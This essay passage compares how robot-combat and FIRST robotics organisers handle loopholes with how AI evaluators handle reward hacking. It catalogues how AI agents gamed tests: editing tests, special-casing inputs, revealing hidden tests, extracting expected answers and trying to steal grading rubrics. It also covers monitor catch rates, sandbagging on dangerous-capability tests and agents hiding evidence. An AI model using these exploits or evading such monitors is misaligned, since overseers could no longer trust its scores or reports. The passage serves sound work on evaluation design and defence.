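The rematch removed the net's advantage without anyone having to decide whether Young had acted in bad faith. But it was a weak deterrent, because a builder has little to lose by trying a hidden trick if the worst outcome is another fight on normal terms. For 2016, BattleBots banned "fouling devices such as glue, nets, fishing line, ball bearings and such". The new wording names nets and also covers similar devices, however they reach the opponent.

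Other contests define the problem differently. RoboGames bans weapons and defences that stop combat completely for both robots, and lists nets as an example. The example matters because the definition alone might not have covered Young's net, which stopped only Ghost Raptor. RoboJackets bans any component designed to tangle in an opponent's moving parts. It also requires approval for anything that could tangle, whatever its purpose, so the organiser doesn't have to prove why a builder added it. This approval requirement is the most robust of these rules. In an exhibition fight, Young fitted foam to his robot's arm to jam another spinning blade, which a ban on nets alone would not have covered.

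### When to trust the officials

The combat league NHRL goes further in its 2025 rules by making good faith a general duty. It asks builders to design and compete "with the Spirit of the Rules in mind" and discourages them from exploiting loopholes or ambiguities. Under one rule, officials can judge good faith from behaviour. Every robot needs an active weapon and may have to demonstrate it. If a robot passes the demonstration but then hardly uses the weapon, officials may conclude that the builder never meant to use it as tested. They then warn the builder and may disqualify the robot or bar it from later events. Officials might also misjudge an honest builder whose weapon didn't suit a particular opponent, so a warning is a reasonable first step.

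Broad discretion works best when the same few people make all the decisions and builders can consult them beforehand. It suits a single league better than FIRST's hundreds of matches in different places. It also requires trust that the officials' interests won't bias their decisions. BattleBots gave itself and its television producer final authority over the 2016 rules, and teams could not appeal. It also openly chose some contestants partly for their entertainment value. That is acceptable for a show, but an AI evaluator that depends on a developer for money or access would need an outside reviewer before asking the public to trust its discretion.

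### Counting a gamed success

An AI evaluator must decide how to treat a run that reached the right result by gaming the test. NIST puts much of the responsibility on evaluators to design tasks and scoring that capture the test's intended purpose and are hard to subvert. This is especially difficult with agents, because a model that can write and run code can reach unintended solutions in many ways. Evaluators therefore read transcripts as well as scores. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes improvements to its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance.

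The frequency of gaming depends heavily on the test and on what the evaluator counts:

| Evaluator | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| METR | At least 16% | Successful runs that involved cheating, on tasks of eight hours or more |
| METR | About 80% | Attempts in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the scoring of an early version of MirrorCode |
| CAISI, US | At least 4.8% | Logs with successful cheating on one internal benchmark |
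| AISI, UK | Every model checked | Models that tried to cheat at least some of the time in cyber tests |

The first figure comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). The second comes from MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), which also reports that the model tried several elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric. These numbers can't support a ranking of the evaluators or show a trend, because some count attempts and others count only successes.

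METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of gamed runs can matter. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR detected Sol exploiting the tests at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In some runs, Sol used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer.

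METR's standard method counts such runs as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raises it to about 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so there is very little evidence at the upper end. METR considers estimates this long unreliable and didn't think Sol was far ahead of other leading models.

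Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, with 50 honest successes, 10 gamed successes and 40 failures. Its score is 60% if gamed runs count as successes, 50% if they count as failures and about 56% if the evaluator leaves them out (50 of 90). An evaluator who leaves them out assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. That may be wrong, since agents may resort to gaming when a task is hard.

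Counting gamed runs as failures is a good default for a leaderboard because developers then gain nothing from a model that games the test. But the resulting score isn't an estimate of what the model can do. Cursor showed this by rerunning Opus 4.8 without access to the fixes. An evaluator who needs an estimate has to close the loophole and run the tasks again, much as the BattleBots referees ordered a rematch without the net.

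### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

Reviewers often disagree about whether an agent gamed a task or found a legitimate solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of this uncertainty by using programming tasks that no correct program can pass. NIST cited this paper for its finding about impossible tasks.

The researchers altered tests from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench. Suppose a function should return 4 when its input is 2. A "one-off" change makes the test require 5 instead. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a second one that requires 5. The researchers instruct the agent to follow the written specification and leave the tests alone, so if it passes, it must have broken the specification or changed the tests.

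Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. To check them on SWE-bench, the researchers ran both the original correct patch and an empty patch. If either one passed, the task wasn't impossible, so they removed it. This eliminated 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do this on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

Agents found four ways to pass:

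- They edited the tests.
- They recognised a test's input and returned the answer it wanted.
- They counted calls to the function, so that it could return 4 the first time and 5 the second.
- They returned a special object that the program treated as equal to anything.

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. Making the tests read-only therefore helped much more with some models than with others. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

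GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which involve a single file. These rates describe 2025 models on tasks without an honest solution, so they don't show how often an agent cheats when it can do the work. They are more useful for comparing instructions:

| GPT-5 on tasks with conflicting tests | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, loose instructions | 92% |
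| LiveCodeBench, strict instructions | 1% |
| SWE-bench, looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, strict instructions and an option to ask for human help | 9% |

The loosest instructions told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. The strictest told it to stop if a test was wrong, explain the problem and not write code just to get past the test. With the strictest instructions, GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that it had cheated there because the looser instructions didn't make clear which order took priority. That can't be the main explanation on SWE-bench, where it cheated more than half the time despite the strict instructions.

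The option in the last row of the table worked somewhat like FIRST's question system, except that the agent could use it during the test. The agent could submit a phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run. This option also reduced o3's cheating from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It only slightly lowered performance on the original tasks.

A robot builder can spend weeks with the manual, but a model may never see a rule that appears only on the benchmark's website, so organisers should put important rules in the model's instructions. They should also give the model a way to report a broken task, and not count an accurate report as an ordinary failure.

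### What a reviewer's mistakes do to the score

ImpossibleBench can also test the reviewers, because every pass is known cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Evaluators also need to test monitors on honest runs, because a monitor that flagged every run would catch all the cheating.

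Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 runs, of which 50 (5%) are gamed. A reviewer catches 80% of the gamed runs and wrongly flags 2% of the other 950. The reviewer therefore flags 59 runs, 40 gamed and 19 honest, and misses 10 gamed ones. Almost a third of the accusations are wrong.

The proportion depends on how common gaming is:

| Gamed runs in 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
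|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | about 20 | 29% |
| 50 | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 160 | 128 | about 17 | 88% |

The same reviewer's flags can be fairly reliable for a model that games often but mostly wrong for one that rarely does. An organiser who removed every entry with a flagged run would punish many honest developers. But a reviewer with these error rates can still correct an overall score quite well. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 runs passed, including all 50 gamed ones, so the score without gaming is 55%. The reviewer removes 40 gamed passes and about 11 honest ones, and its other wrong flags fall on runs that had failed anyway. The corrected score is 54.9%, because the 10 gamed passes it missed nearly cancel the honest ones it removed.

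This balance depends on how often the reviewer is wrong. If the reviewer catches only 42% of the gamed runs, the corrected score is 56.8%. The errors may also affect some models more than others, for example if one tends to write unusual but honest code.

### Panels and appeals

A person can check the 59 flagged runs in about 20 hours at 20 minutes each, compared with more than 330 hours for all 1,000. The evaluator should also read a random sample of the unflagged runs, because they include the 10 gamed runs that the reviewer missed. This is still a rough check, since a sample of 100 of the 941 unflagged runs would turn up one gamed run on average and none about a third of the time.

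Some cases will still be hard to decide. RoboGames and RoboJackets have three judges decide close fights. If three reviewers each make the wrong decision 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Three copies of the same model would probably share many mistakes, so a panel should include people or models from different developers.

A panel also needs to agree on what it is deciding. In 2016, BattleBots judges divided five points between the two robots, with two for aggression and one each for control, damage and strategy. Accidental attacks and pushing with a wedge didn't count as aggression. Transcript reviewers could similarly record whether the agent obtained forbidden information, whether that affected the result, whether the instructions had prohibited the action and whether the agent hid it. Reviewers who disagree about whether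 the agent cheated may well agree on most of these points.

Appeals are more practical in AI tests than in robot matches, because reviewers have a transcript and no audience is waiting for the next run. However, they can bias the score, because a developer will appeal a wrong accusation but has no reason to report a gamed run that the reviewer missed. In the example above, a perfect appeals panel would restore the 11 honest passes and raise the score from 54.9% to 56%, further from the true 55%. Appeals are still necessary if an accusation will damage a developer's reputation, but the evaluator should check unflagged passes just as carefully before changing the score.

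### Whose intent matters

"Intent" can mean the organiser's purpose or the entrant's motive, but only the organiser's purpose matters when deciding whether a score is valid. If an agent passed a programming test by reading the expected answer, the pass is poor evidence of programming skill, whether the agent meant to cheat, misunderstood the task or found the answer by accident. FIRST treats the broken upright similarly, penalising the blocked path even though nobody planned the damage.

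This approach still requires judgement. For example, copying a fix from an older commit may be gaming in a test of debugging but not in a test of maintenance work. The organisers can settle such cases in advance by writing down what they want to measure, but they can't do the same for an agent's motive, which they may be unable to discover even after the test.

Motive matters more for deciding what to do about the entrant, so Terminal-Bench has good reason to punish a developer's tampering more harshly than a model's. Evaluators can examine a model's behaviour without settling whether it has intentions in the human sense. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) includes a question about what an agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to users, erasing evidence or choosing a method less likely to get it caught. An agent that does these things is more worrying than one that follows an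 ambiguous instruction too literally, even if both gain the same points.

The absence of such signs is weaker evidence. An agent may leave its exploit visible because it didn't expect anyone to look, or because it had no instruction against the exploit. An evaluator can learn more by stating the rule clearly and running the task again. If the agent then looks for another way around the rule, a misunderstanding is a much less likely explanation.

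## Changing the rules after an exploit is found

An evaluator who finds an unclear instruction can reword it and run the agent again the same day. Robot contest organisers have less freedom, because by the time a loophole shows up, teams have spent weeks building and programming machines to fit the old wording. The organisers can fix the rule during the season or wait and replace the whole task. FIRST does both, and often explains its fixes in writing.

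### One rule from February to April

In FIRST's 2026 game, between 360 and 408 pieces of fuel lie across the middle of the field at the start, about half on each side of the centre line. A robot programmed to cross the line in the first 20 seconds can collect fuel from its opponents' half. FIRST wanted teams to be able to try such programs, so rule G403 let robots cross, but made it a 15-point foul for a robot to touch an opponent once its bumpers were completely over the line.

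A team could still gain from a collision. Suppose an opposing robot's program would have scored 25 pieces, worth 25 points. A robot that drove across and knocked that robot off course would deny the opponents those 25 points and give them 15 for the foul, a net gain of 10 for its own team. A robot that got in the way without touching another robot would concede no foul points.

On February 3, while teams were still building their robots, FIRST's *Team Update 07* (2026) listed deliberately crossing the line and hitting an opponent to interfere with its program as egregious behaviour. The head referee could now show a card for it, which made the 15-point trade much less attractive. On March 17, FIRST's *Team Update 17* (2026) exempted robots that had not broken G403 from two other rules about contact during those 20 seconds. A robot that stayed on its own side no longer risked a penalty for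 colliding with one that had crossed over.

The problem continued, and on April 21 FIRST's *Team Update 22* (2026) changed the rule for the season's final event, the FIRST Championship. FIRST had seen some robots cross to get in opponents' way. Others crossed to collect fuel, taking varying care to avoid opponents, and some crossed by accident after a programming error or while "surfing" on loose fuel. Referees had trouble telling these apart, which led to inconsistent calls. FIRST therefore banned complete crossings in the autonomous period, whatever the reason, and added blocking to the behaviour that could earn a card.

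| What a robot does in the first 20 seconds | After Update 07 | At the Championship |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses, collects fuel and avoids opponents | No penalty | 15 points |
| Slides across by accident and touches nobody | No penalty | 15 points |
| Crosses and bumps an opponent by accident | 15 points | 30 points |
| Crosses and blocks an opponent on purpose, without contact | No listed penalty | 15 points and possibly a card |
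| Crosses and hits an opponent on purpose | 15 points and possibly a card | 30 points and possibly a card |

This rule change hurt teams that had crossed skilfully and harmed nobody, because they could no longer use a program that had been legal at every earlier event. They only had to change code, which usually needs no new inspection, but they had little time. FIRST closed its public question system at noon the next day, and written questions for the drivers' meeting were due on April 29.

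The new rule, G403, still allows a robot that straddles the line to bump an opponent just beyond it, because the robot hasn't completely crossed. But the robot can reach only about one robot's length into the other half, and a referee can see from its position whether it has broken the rule.

### A contact rule that became looser

FIRST also rewrote its rules on contact between robots several times that season. Rules G415 and G416 protect the parts inside a robot's frame, which its bumpers are supposed to shield. These rules caused trouble because some teams made the parts that hold fuel part of the bumper and others didn't. On February 27, FIRST conceded in *Team Update 14* (2026) that it "had not fully thought through" what this meant for enforcement. It relaxed the limits on parts that flex outward and changed the contact rules so that referees could treat both designs alike. FIRST acknowledged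 that this might frustrate teams that had worked hard to comply with the original rules.

The next difficulty was deciding which robot had caused a collision. Until March 10, a robot had to be moving towards its opponent to count as initiating contact. FIRST's *Team Update 16* (2026) made this a judgement call based on both robots' speeds and directions. To count as initiating contact, a robot generally also had to have a reasonable chance of avoiding it.

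Three weeks later, FIRST's *Team Update 19* (2026) replaced both rules. FIRST explained that the size of the fuel, the height of the bumpers and the nature of the game had led many robots to touch inside each other's frames, and that referees had to watch every encounter for "even the smallest illegal contact". Under the new G415, contact counts only if it damages or functionally impairs the other robot, and only if the robot that caused it is completely outside its own alliance's zone. Purely cosmetic damage doesn't count. FIRST admitted it had put teams and referees in a "difficult position" and said it would try to avoid this in future games.

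Teams with delicate parts lost some protection, and teams that competed earlier in March had played under the stricter wording. FIRST also had to correct five published answers in its question system, so a team that relied on an old answer could be wrong about the rules through no fault of its own.

Update 19 loosened the contact rules and Update 22 tightened the crossing rule, but both made the referee's job easier. A referee can see a disabled robot more easily than a brief touch, and a robot's position more easily than its builders' purpose. Benchmark makers can likewise choose fixes that are easy to check. If they forbid an agent to "look up the answer", a reviewer has to work out why it opened a page, whereas if they block a list of addresses, the reviewer only has to check the network log. Like the crossing ban, the block will also stop some honest work.

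Frequent rule changes are hard for teams to keep up with, even when each change is sensible. FIRST numbered its 2026 updates from 00 to 22. On March 31, FIRST's *Team Blast* (2026), an email to teams, told them to understand all the changes before their next event and said Update 19 would come out later that day. A small team with no one to read the updates was more likely to break a new rule by accident.

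### Fairness to teams that have already built

In 2010, the organisers of MARC, an off-season event, had to decide whether to change the rules of that year's FIRST game, Breakaway, after teams had already built their robots. They thought most of the suggested changes were good, but they rejected those that would have changed the game, because some teams could rebuild their robots while others had no workshop outside the season. They accepted only changes that improved the game "without specifically benefitting any design decisions teams made during build season" (MARC, 2010).

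Many of the changes MARC accepted removed a difficult decision for referees. Robots earned a bonus for hanging off the floor at the end of a match, and referees had been judging whether a robot was still moving when time ran out. MARC instead had them score the match once everything came to rest, or after ten seconds at the latest. It also dropped the penalty for parts that came loose by accident. Previously, referees penalized a robot if a loose part dragged behind it, but not if the part fell off completely.

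The changes didn't affect all teams equally. MARC kept the red card for deliberately hitting a robot at its tower in the final period, but only if that robot could lift itself. Teams that had built robots without a lift therefore lost some protection.

MARC's principle works best for flaws that nobody has built a strategy around. If one team has built its robot around a loophole, leaving the rule alone also favors that team over teams that thought the trick was improper. BattleBots handled its shuffling robots by changing the weight bonus between seasons, which closed the loophole but gave builders time to adapt.

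AI developers have a weaker claim to this kind of protection. A developer whose model scored well because of a faulty grader loses nothing it was entitled to when the organisers fix the grader. It has a better case if they change the time limit or the tools, because it may have designed its agent around them in good faith. But the organisers can usually rerun the model under the new conditions, an option MARC's teams did not have.

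### Higher thresholds for stronger teams

Organisers can avoid some of the unfairness by announcing possible changes in advance. FIRST's 2026 manual warned that the thresholds for bonus ranking points might rise at championships. Teams got one extra ranking point for reaching each threshold:

| Bonus | Ordinary events | District championships | FIRST Championship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energized (fuel scored) | 100 | 240 | 360 |
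| Supercharged (fuel scored) | 360 | 360 | 500 |
| Traversal (points for climbing) | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A bonus that every team earns can't separate the teams, which is called a ceiling effect. The higher thresholds address this. An alliance that scores 250 pieces earns the Energized bonus at a district championship but not at the FIRST Championship. The highest threshold, 500, is close to the 504 pieces staged for a match, though robots can score a piece more than once because the hub returns it to the field.

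FIRST's *Team Update 10* (2026) explains how staff choose the thresholds for the FIRST Tech Challenge, the contest for smaller robots. Staff set the thresholds at the start of the season, then compare each week's scores with patterns from past seasons. In November 2026, they left the thresholds unchanged for regional championships even though they expected more alliances to reach them. They may still raise them for the FIRST Championship.

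Raising the threshold for a bonus makes ranking points harder to compare, since the same 250 pieces can earn the bonus at one event and not at another. Organisers should also publish the number of pieces, which remains comparable across events. A higher threshold doesn't close a loophole either. If a trick produces most of a team's points, raising the threshold makes the trick more valuable, because honest play is less likely to reach the threshold.

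### A new game every January

FIRST replaces its game every year, and teams get about six weeks to design, build and program a robot for the new one, according to the Iowa Department of Education's *Building Robots and Life Skills* (2026). The change makes a robot that depends on a quirk of last year's field useless, so the organizers don't need to write a rule against it.

Team 469's 2010 robot shows how specific such a machine can be. In Breakaway, robots scored one point for each football they put in a goal, and scored balls came back onto the field. FIRSTwiki's *BREAKAWAY* describes how the robot sat at its alliance's tower, caught the returning balls and sent them back towards the goal in a "semi-infinite loop". If one ball took ten seconds to go round, it could score 12 points in the two minutes of driver control, as many as scoring each of the field's 12 balls once. The robot broke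 no rule, and building it took real engineering, but it avoided most of the work of finding and moving balls.

The next game used different equipment, so the robot had nothing to catch. But the same strategy can work again in any game where the field returns scored pieces to play. FIRST's 2026 ban on catching fuel as it leaves the hub would have stopped a similar loop.

Other designs outlast the game they were built for. Team 71 won the 2002 world championship with a "flop bot", which started upright to satisfy the size rules and then tipped onto its side for the rest of the match. Its record was 30 wins, 14 losses and 4 ties. The Blue Alliance, a FIRST fan site, calls the robot a "game-breaker" in its *History Lesson* and recalls that it was nearly impossible to stop in the elimination rounds.

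The 2003 game made Team 71's machine obsolete, but not the idea of tipping over. Other teams built successful flop bots in 2004, 2005 and 2008, and one won the world championship in 2005. New bumper rules eventually ended the design. A new game removes tricks that depend on the old field, but removing a trick that depends on how robots start or how inspectors measure them requires changing the permanent rules.

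FIRST therefore carries many rules from one season to the next and calls them "evergreen". In January 2026, FIRST's *REBUILT TeamUpdate Combined* listed the changes to these rules. For example, all teams must now reweigh their robots before the playoffs, which helps inspectors spot changes that need another inspection. Rules for a new game can also reflect an old problem. The 2026–27 rules for the FIRST Tech Challenge forbid disrupting the other side's autonomous period and give each alliance priority on its own half. They don't ban crossing into the other half outright, but warn that it is risky and may look strategic. Referees therefore have to make the judgement that FIRST had removed at the Championship in April.

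The main drawback of replacing a game is that nobody can compare old scores with new ones. If one robot scored 12 balls in 2010 and another scored 100 pieces of fuel in 2026, we can't tell from the scores which was better. A team that had kept its old robot couldn't usefully enter it in the new game either. Billingsley's redesign of the micromouse maze changed less, since mice still had to find their way through a walled maze, but old times still couldn't be compared with new ones. AI test organisers have an advantage here because they can give the same model both the old and the new test.

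### Correcting problems without losing the old scores

Epoch AI's records for FrontierMath show how to make small repairs to a test. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) on Tier 4, the hardest tier, because they were increasingly running out. It also changed the version number to 1.1.0 and reran a selection of recent, strong models, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

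In January 2026, Epoch AI found two faulty Tier 4 problems. In one, the question was sound but the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers, and five models got credit. In the other, the question itself was wrong, so regrading wasn't enough. Epoch AI reran every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and two of them solved the corrected problem. Leaving out the weaker models saved money and probably changed little, because they were unlikely to solve it. Each of the 48 private problems is worth about 2 percentage points of a model's score on that set.

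A much larger repair followed. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on June 12, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final share at 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. If it was impossible to get credit for any of those 19 faulty problems, a perfect solver would have scored only 62% on the old tier, and readers could easily have mistaken that ceiling for a limit of the models.

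Epoch AI also calculated new scores for a selection of older models. Scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch AI's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) infers that the old version had marked correct answers as wrong. That is probably the main reason scores rose, though removing problems that nobody could solve would also have raised them.

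Without those recalculated scores, a chart could badly mislead readers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4. Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on the new one, but only part of that 50-point difference comes from a better model. Both tests are called FrontierMath Tier 4, so the version number needs to appear beside the score.

### Linking two versions

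Organisers can estimate how much of a difference comes from the test by running the same models on both versions. Suppose three models take both, and a newer model, D, takes only the new one:

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 52% |
| B | 50% | 63% |
| C | 60% | 74% |
| D | Not run | 85% |

The three pairs of scores lie on a straight line:

new score = 8 + 1.1 × old score

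D's 85% therefore corresponds to (85 − 8) / 1.1, or 70%, on the old version. D is 11 points better than C on the new scale, or 10 on the old. Comparing C's old score with D's new one would show an improvement of 25 points, but 14 of those come from the change of version.

Real scores won't fit a line so neatly. On a test of 48 problems, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so three models give only a rough link between old and new scores. The line also fails at high scores, since it would turn an old score of 100% into 118%. D's result is outside the range the three models cover, which makes the estimate less certain.

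The choice of models also affects the result. A model that had memorised answers to the old test would gain less from the change than one that had not. If the organisers used several models that had memorised answers, the new test would look harder than it is, and they would overestimate how well later models would have done on the old test. They should therefore use models from several developers, with a wide range of scores.

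Organisers can also compare old and new models on the problems that are unchanged between versions. FrontierMath's Tier 4 has 31 of these, since Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original 50. The organisers don't need to rerun the old models if the harness and token budget are the same and they kept the result for each problem, not just the total. This is especially useful when a developer has withdrawn an old model.

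Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so not every model has to take every test. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. With a combined scale, evaluators can keep comparing models after a benchmark is retired, but the overall score can hide that two models are good at different things.

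### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was made to fix flaws in the original SWE-bench, which came out in 2023 with real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. Some of the original tests rejected correct solutions, and some problem descriptions left out necessary details. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three experts on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why this review wasn't enough.

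By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI looked at 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests demanded a particular implementation. For example, one test imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix without that name failed.
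- In 26, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.
- Seven had other faults.

If nobody could honestly pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score was 83.6%, less than three points above the record. The slowdown was therefore weak evidence of whether models were still improving.

Some models did pass such problems, which was a more serious problem for the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full set. In one, the tests required an option that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the option from a later release of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, about every task. Each could reproduce the original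 fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. The concern is fair, but OpenAI's own model was among those it caught, and outsiders can check its examples because the tasks are public. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also moved its public dashboard to the new benchmark because models were approaching the ceiling of the old one, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

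The replacement soon had the same problem. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit in which AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the tasks to be broken. Human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test.

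An 80.3% score is strange for a benchmark in which 30% of the tasks are broken, because even a model that solved every sound task would also have had to pass about a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had weak tests that accepted incomplete fixes. Copying may explain other passes, because an agent that finds the developers' own fix will pass even a test that rejects every other correct solution. Overly strict tests therefore give an advantage to agents that look up answers, as Cursor found Opus 4.8 doing in many runs on this benchmark.

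SWE-bench Pro had harder tasks in more programming languages, but they still came from the history of software projects. Programmers had written the task descriptions and tests for colleagues who could ask each other questions, not as self-contained exams. New tasks made the same way were likely to have the same faults, much as flop bots came back in new games. Similarly, BenchJack's patches didn't last on benchmarks with poor isolation. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models, which will cost more.

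### When the old test is almost full and the new one almost empty

Linking works only if some models score well away from zero and 100% on both tests. Soon after its release, the revised FrontierMath Tier 4 had little room left for higher scores. Digital Applied reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 scored about 88%, which corresponds to about 36 of the 41 unpublished problems. A later model could solve only about five more, however much better it was.

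In September 2026, Epoch AI launched a much harder test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It contains 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. For each problem, a model has a $300 budget to produce a proof or disproof that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and four other models solved none. These scores can't be used to link the new test to Tier 4, because four of the five models are tied at zero.

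The ARC-AGI series had the same gap when its third version replaced static puzzles with games, because the leading systems' first scores were too close to zero to compare with scores on the earlier puzzles. Vakde's small model was scored on both of the first two versions, but a model trained only on ARC puzzles is a poor guide to how general models' scores would change between versions. The organisers could have linked the versions better by including some harder puzzles of the old type in the new test, though this would have meant keeping a format they wanted to leave behind.

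The Erdős problems will also need repairs over time. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training. Epoch AI plans to remove the problems solved before a model's training ended and compare all models on the rest. This is fair, but it discards the most informative results. GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems in extra attempts with larger budgets, which Epoch AI reports separately from the benchmark score. If Epoch AI drops those five for a later comparison, GPT-6 Astra will score zero on the remaining 63, the same as the four weaker models. Epoch AI will need to keep displaying the original results to show that the models differed.

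Rerunning models can also be expensive. At $300 per problem, one model's full run on the 68 problems can cost up to $20,400, so running ten older models on a corrected version could cost about $200,000. Organisers who can't afford that should choose three or four models with widely spaced scores and run them on every new version before retiring the old one.

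## When a low score pays: deliberate underperformance and dangerous-capability tests

FIRST's 2010 ranking system could reward a team for losing, and a dangerous-capability evaluation can reward a developer when its model scores poorly, even though organisers usually assume that entrants want high scores.

### A ranking that rewarded the losers

In the qualification matches of Breakaway, the 2010 football game, teams didn't rank by wins. They added up seeding points, which FIRST (2010) calculated as follows, leaving penalties aside:

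- Each team on the winning alliance received its own alliance's score, 5 points for the win and a "coopertition bonus" of twice the losers' score.
- Each team on the losing alliance received the winners' score.
- After a tie, every team received three times its alliance's score.

The bonus gave strong alliances a reason not to beat weak ones by a wide margin. An alliance with a safe lead earned one seeding point by scoring another ball and two if its opponents scored one. But an alliance that was sure to lose earned nothing by scoring for itself and one point for each ball it scored for its opponents.

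Suppose two equally good alliances defend hard and the match ends 3–2. If they agree beforehand that all six robots will score for one side, nobody defends and the match might end 9–0. These scores are invented but realistic: Penfield Robotics (2010), a student team, recorded results of 1–2, 0–3 and 9–0 on one day in March 2010.

| Match | Each winning team | Each losing team |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2, both sides competing | 3 + 5 + 4 = 12 | 3 |
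| 9–0, everyone scoring for one side | 9 + 5 + 0 = 14 | 9 |

Both sides gain from the agreement. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning the real match, which would earn it 7.5 points on average, would do better by volunteering to lose. The teams that aren't playing lose out, because all six on the field gain on them in the ranking.

The agreement also needs little trust. If the losing side changes its mind late in the match and scores a ball for itself, it gains nothing and gives the winners two more points. An agreed tie needs more trust. At 4–4, every team would get 12 points, but if one side scored again before time ran out, its teams would each get 18 and the other side's teams would each get 5.

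The 5 points for winning make such a deal less attractive but don't remove the incentive. Without them, both sides would get 9 points from the 9–0 match and neither would care who won. A team with an even chance of winning would prefer the real match to a certain 9–0 loss only if the bonus for winning were more than 8 points. Even then, two alliances could toss a coin to decide who would win 9–0, and both would expect more points than from a real match.

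In a mid-season correction on March 23, FIRST's *Team Update #18* (2010) separated teams with equal seeding scores by their total coopertition bonus instead of their highest. FIRST said this matched both its original intent and what events were already doing. The tie-breaker slightly favoured real matches, since a 9–0 win earns no bonus, but it affected only tied teams.

The next season's rules were much harder to exploit this way. FIRST's *2011 FRC Game Manual* (2011) gave two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss, the same scale FIRST had used in 2005. An alliance that agreed to lose would now get no qualification points, however many balls it helped to score.

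### Losing on someone else's behalf

Teams can have reasons to lose a match even when wins are rewarded. Alliances change from match to match, so a team's partner in one match is its rival in the overall ranking. FIRST's *Game Rules (G)*, from an earlier season of the FIRST Tech Challenge, therefore forbids teams from asking another alliance to play beneath its ability, agreeing to such a request, or deliberately losing to change the rankings.

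In one of the manual's examples, teams A and B are partners. Team D, from outside their alliance, persuades B not to make the highest climb. A and B lose the match, which keeps A from rising in the ranking and threatening D's place. Another example involves a surrogate, a team that plays an extra match to fill out the schedule. Surrogates earned no seeding points in 2010, so a rival could have asked one to stay away without hurting the surrogate's ranking.

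The rules also forbid a team from lowering its own rank on purpose. A team might want a lower rank because the top-ranked teams choose partners for the playoffs, and being chosen by a strong team may be better than leading a weak alliance.

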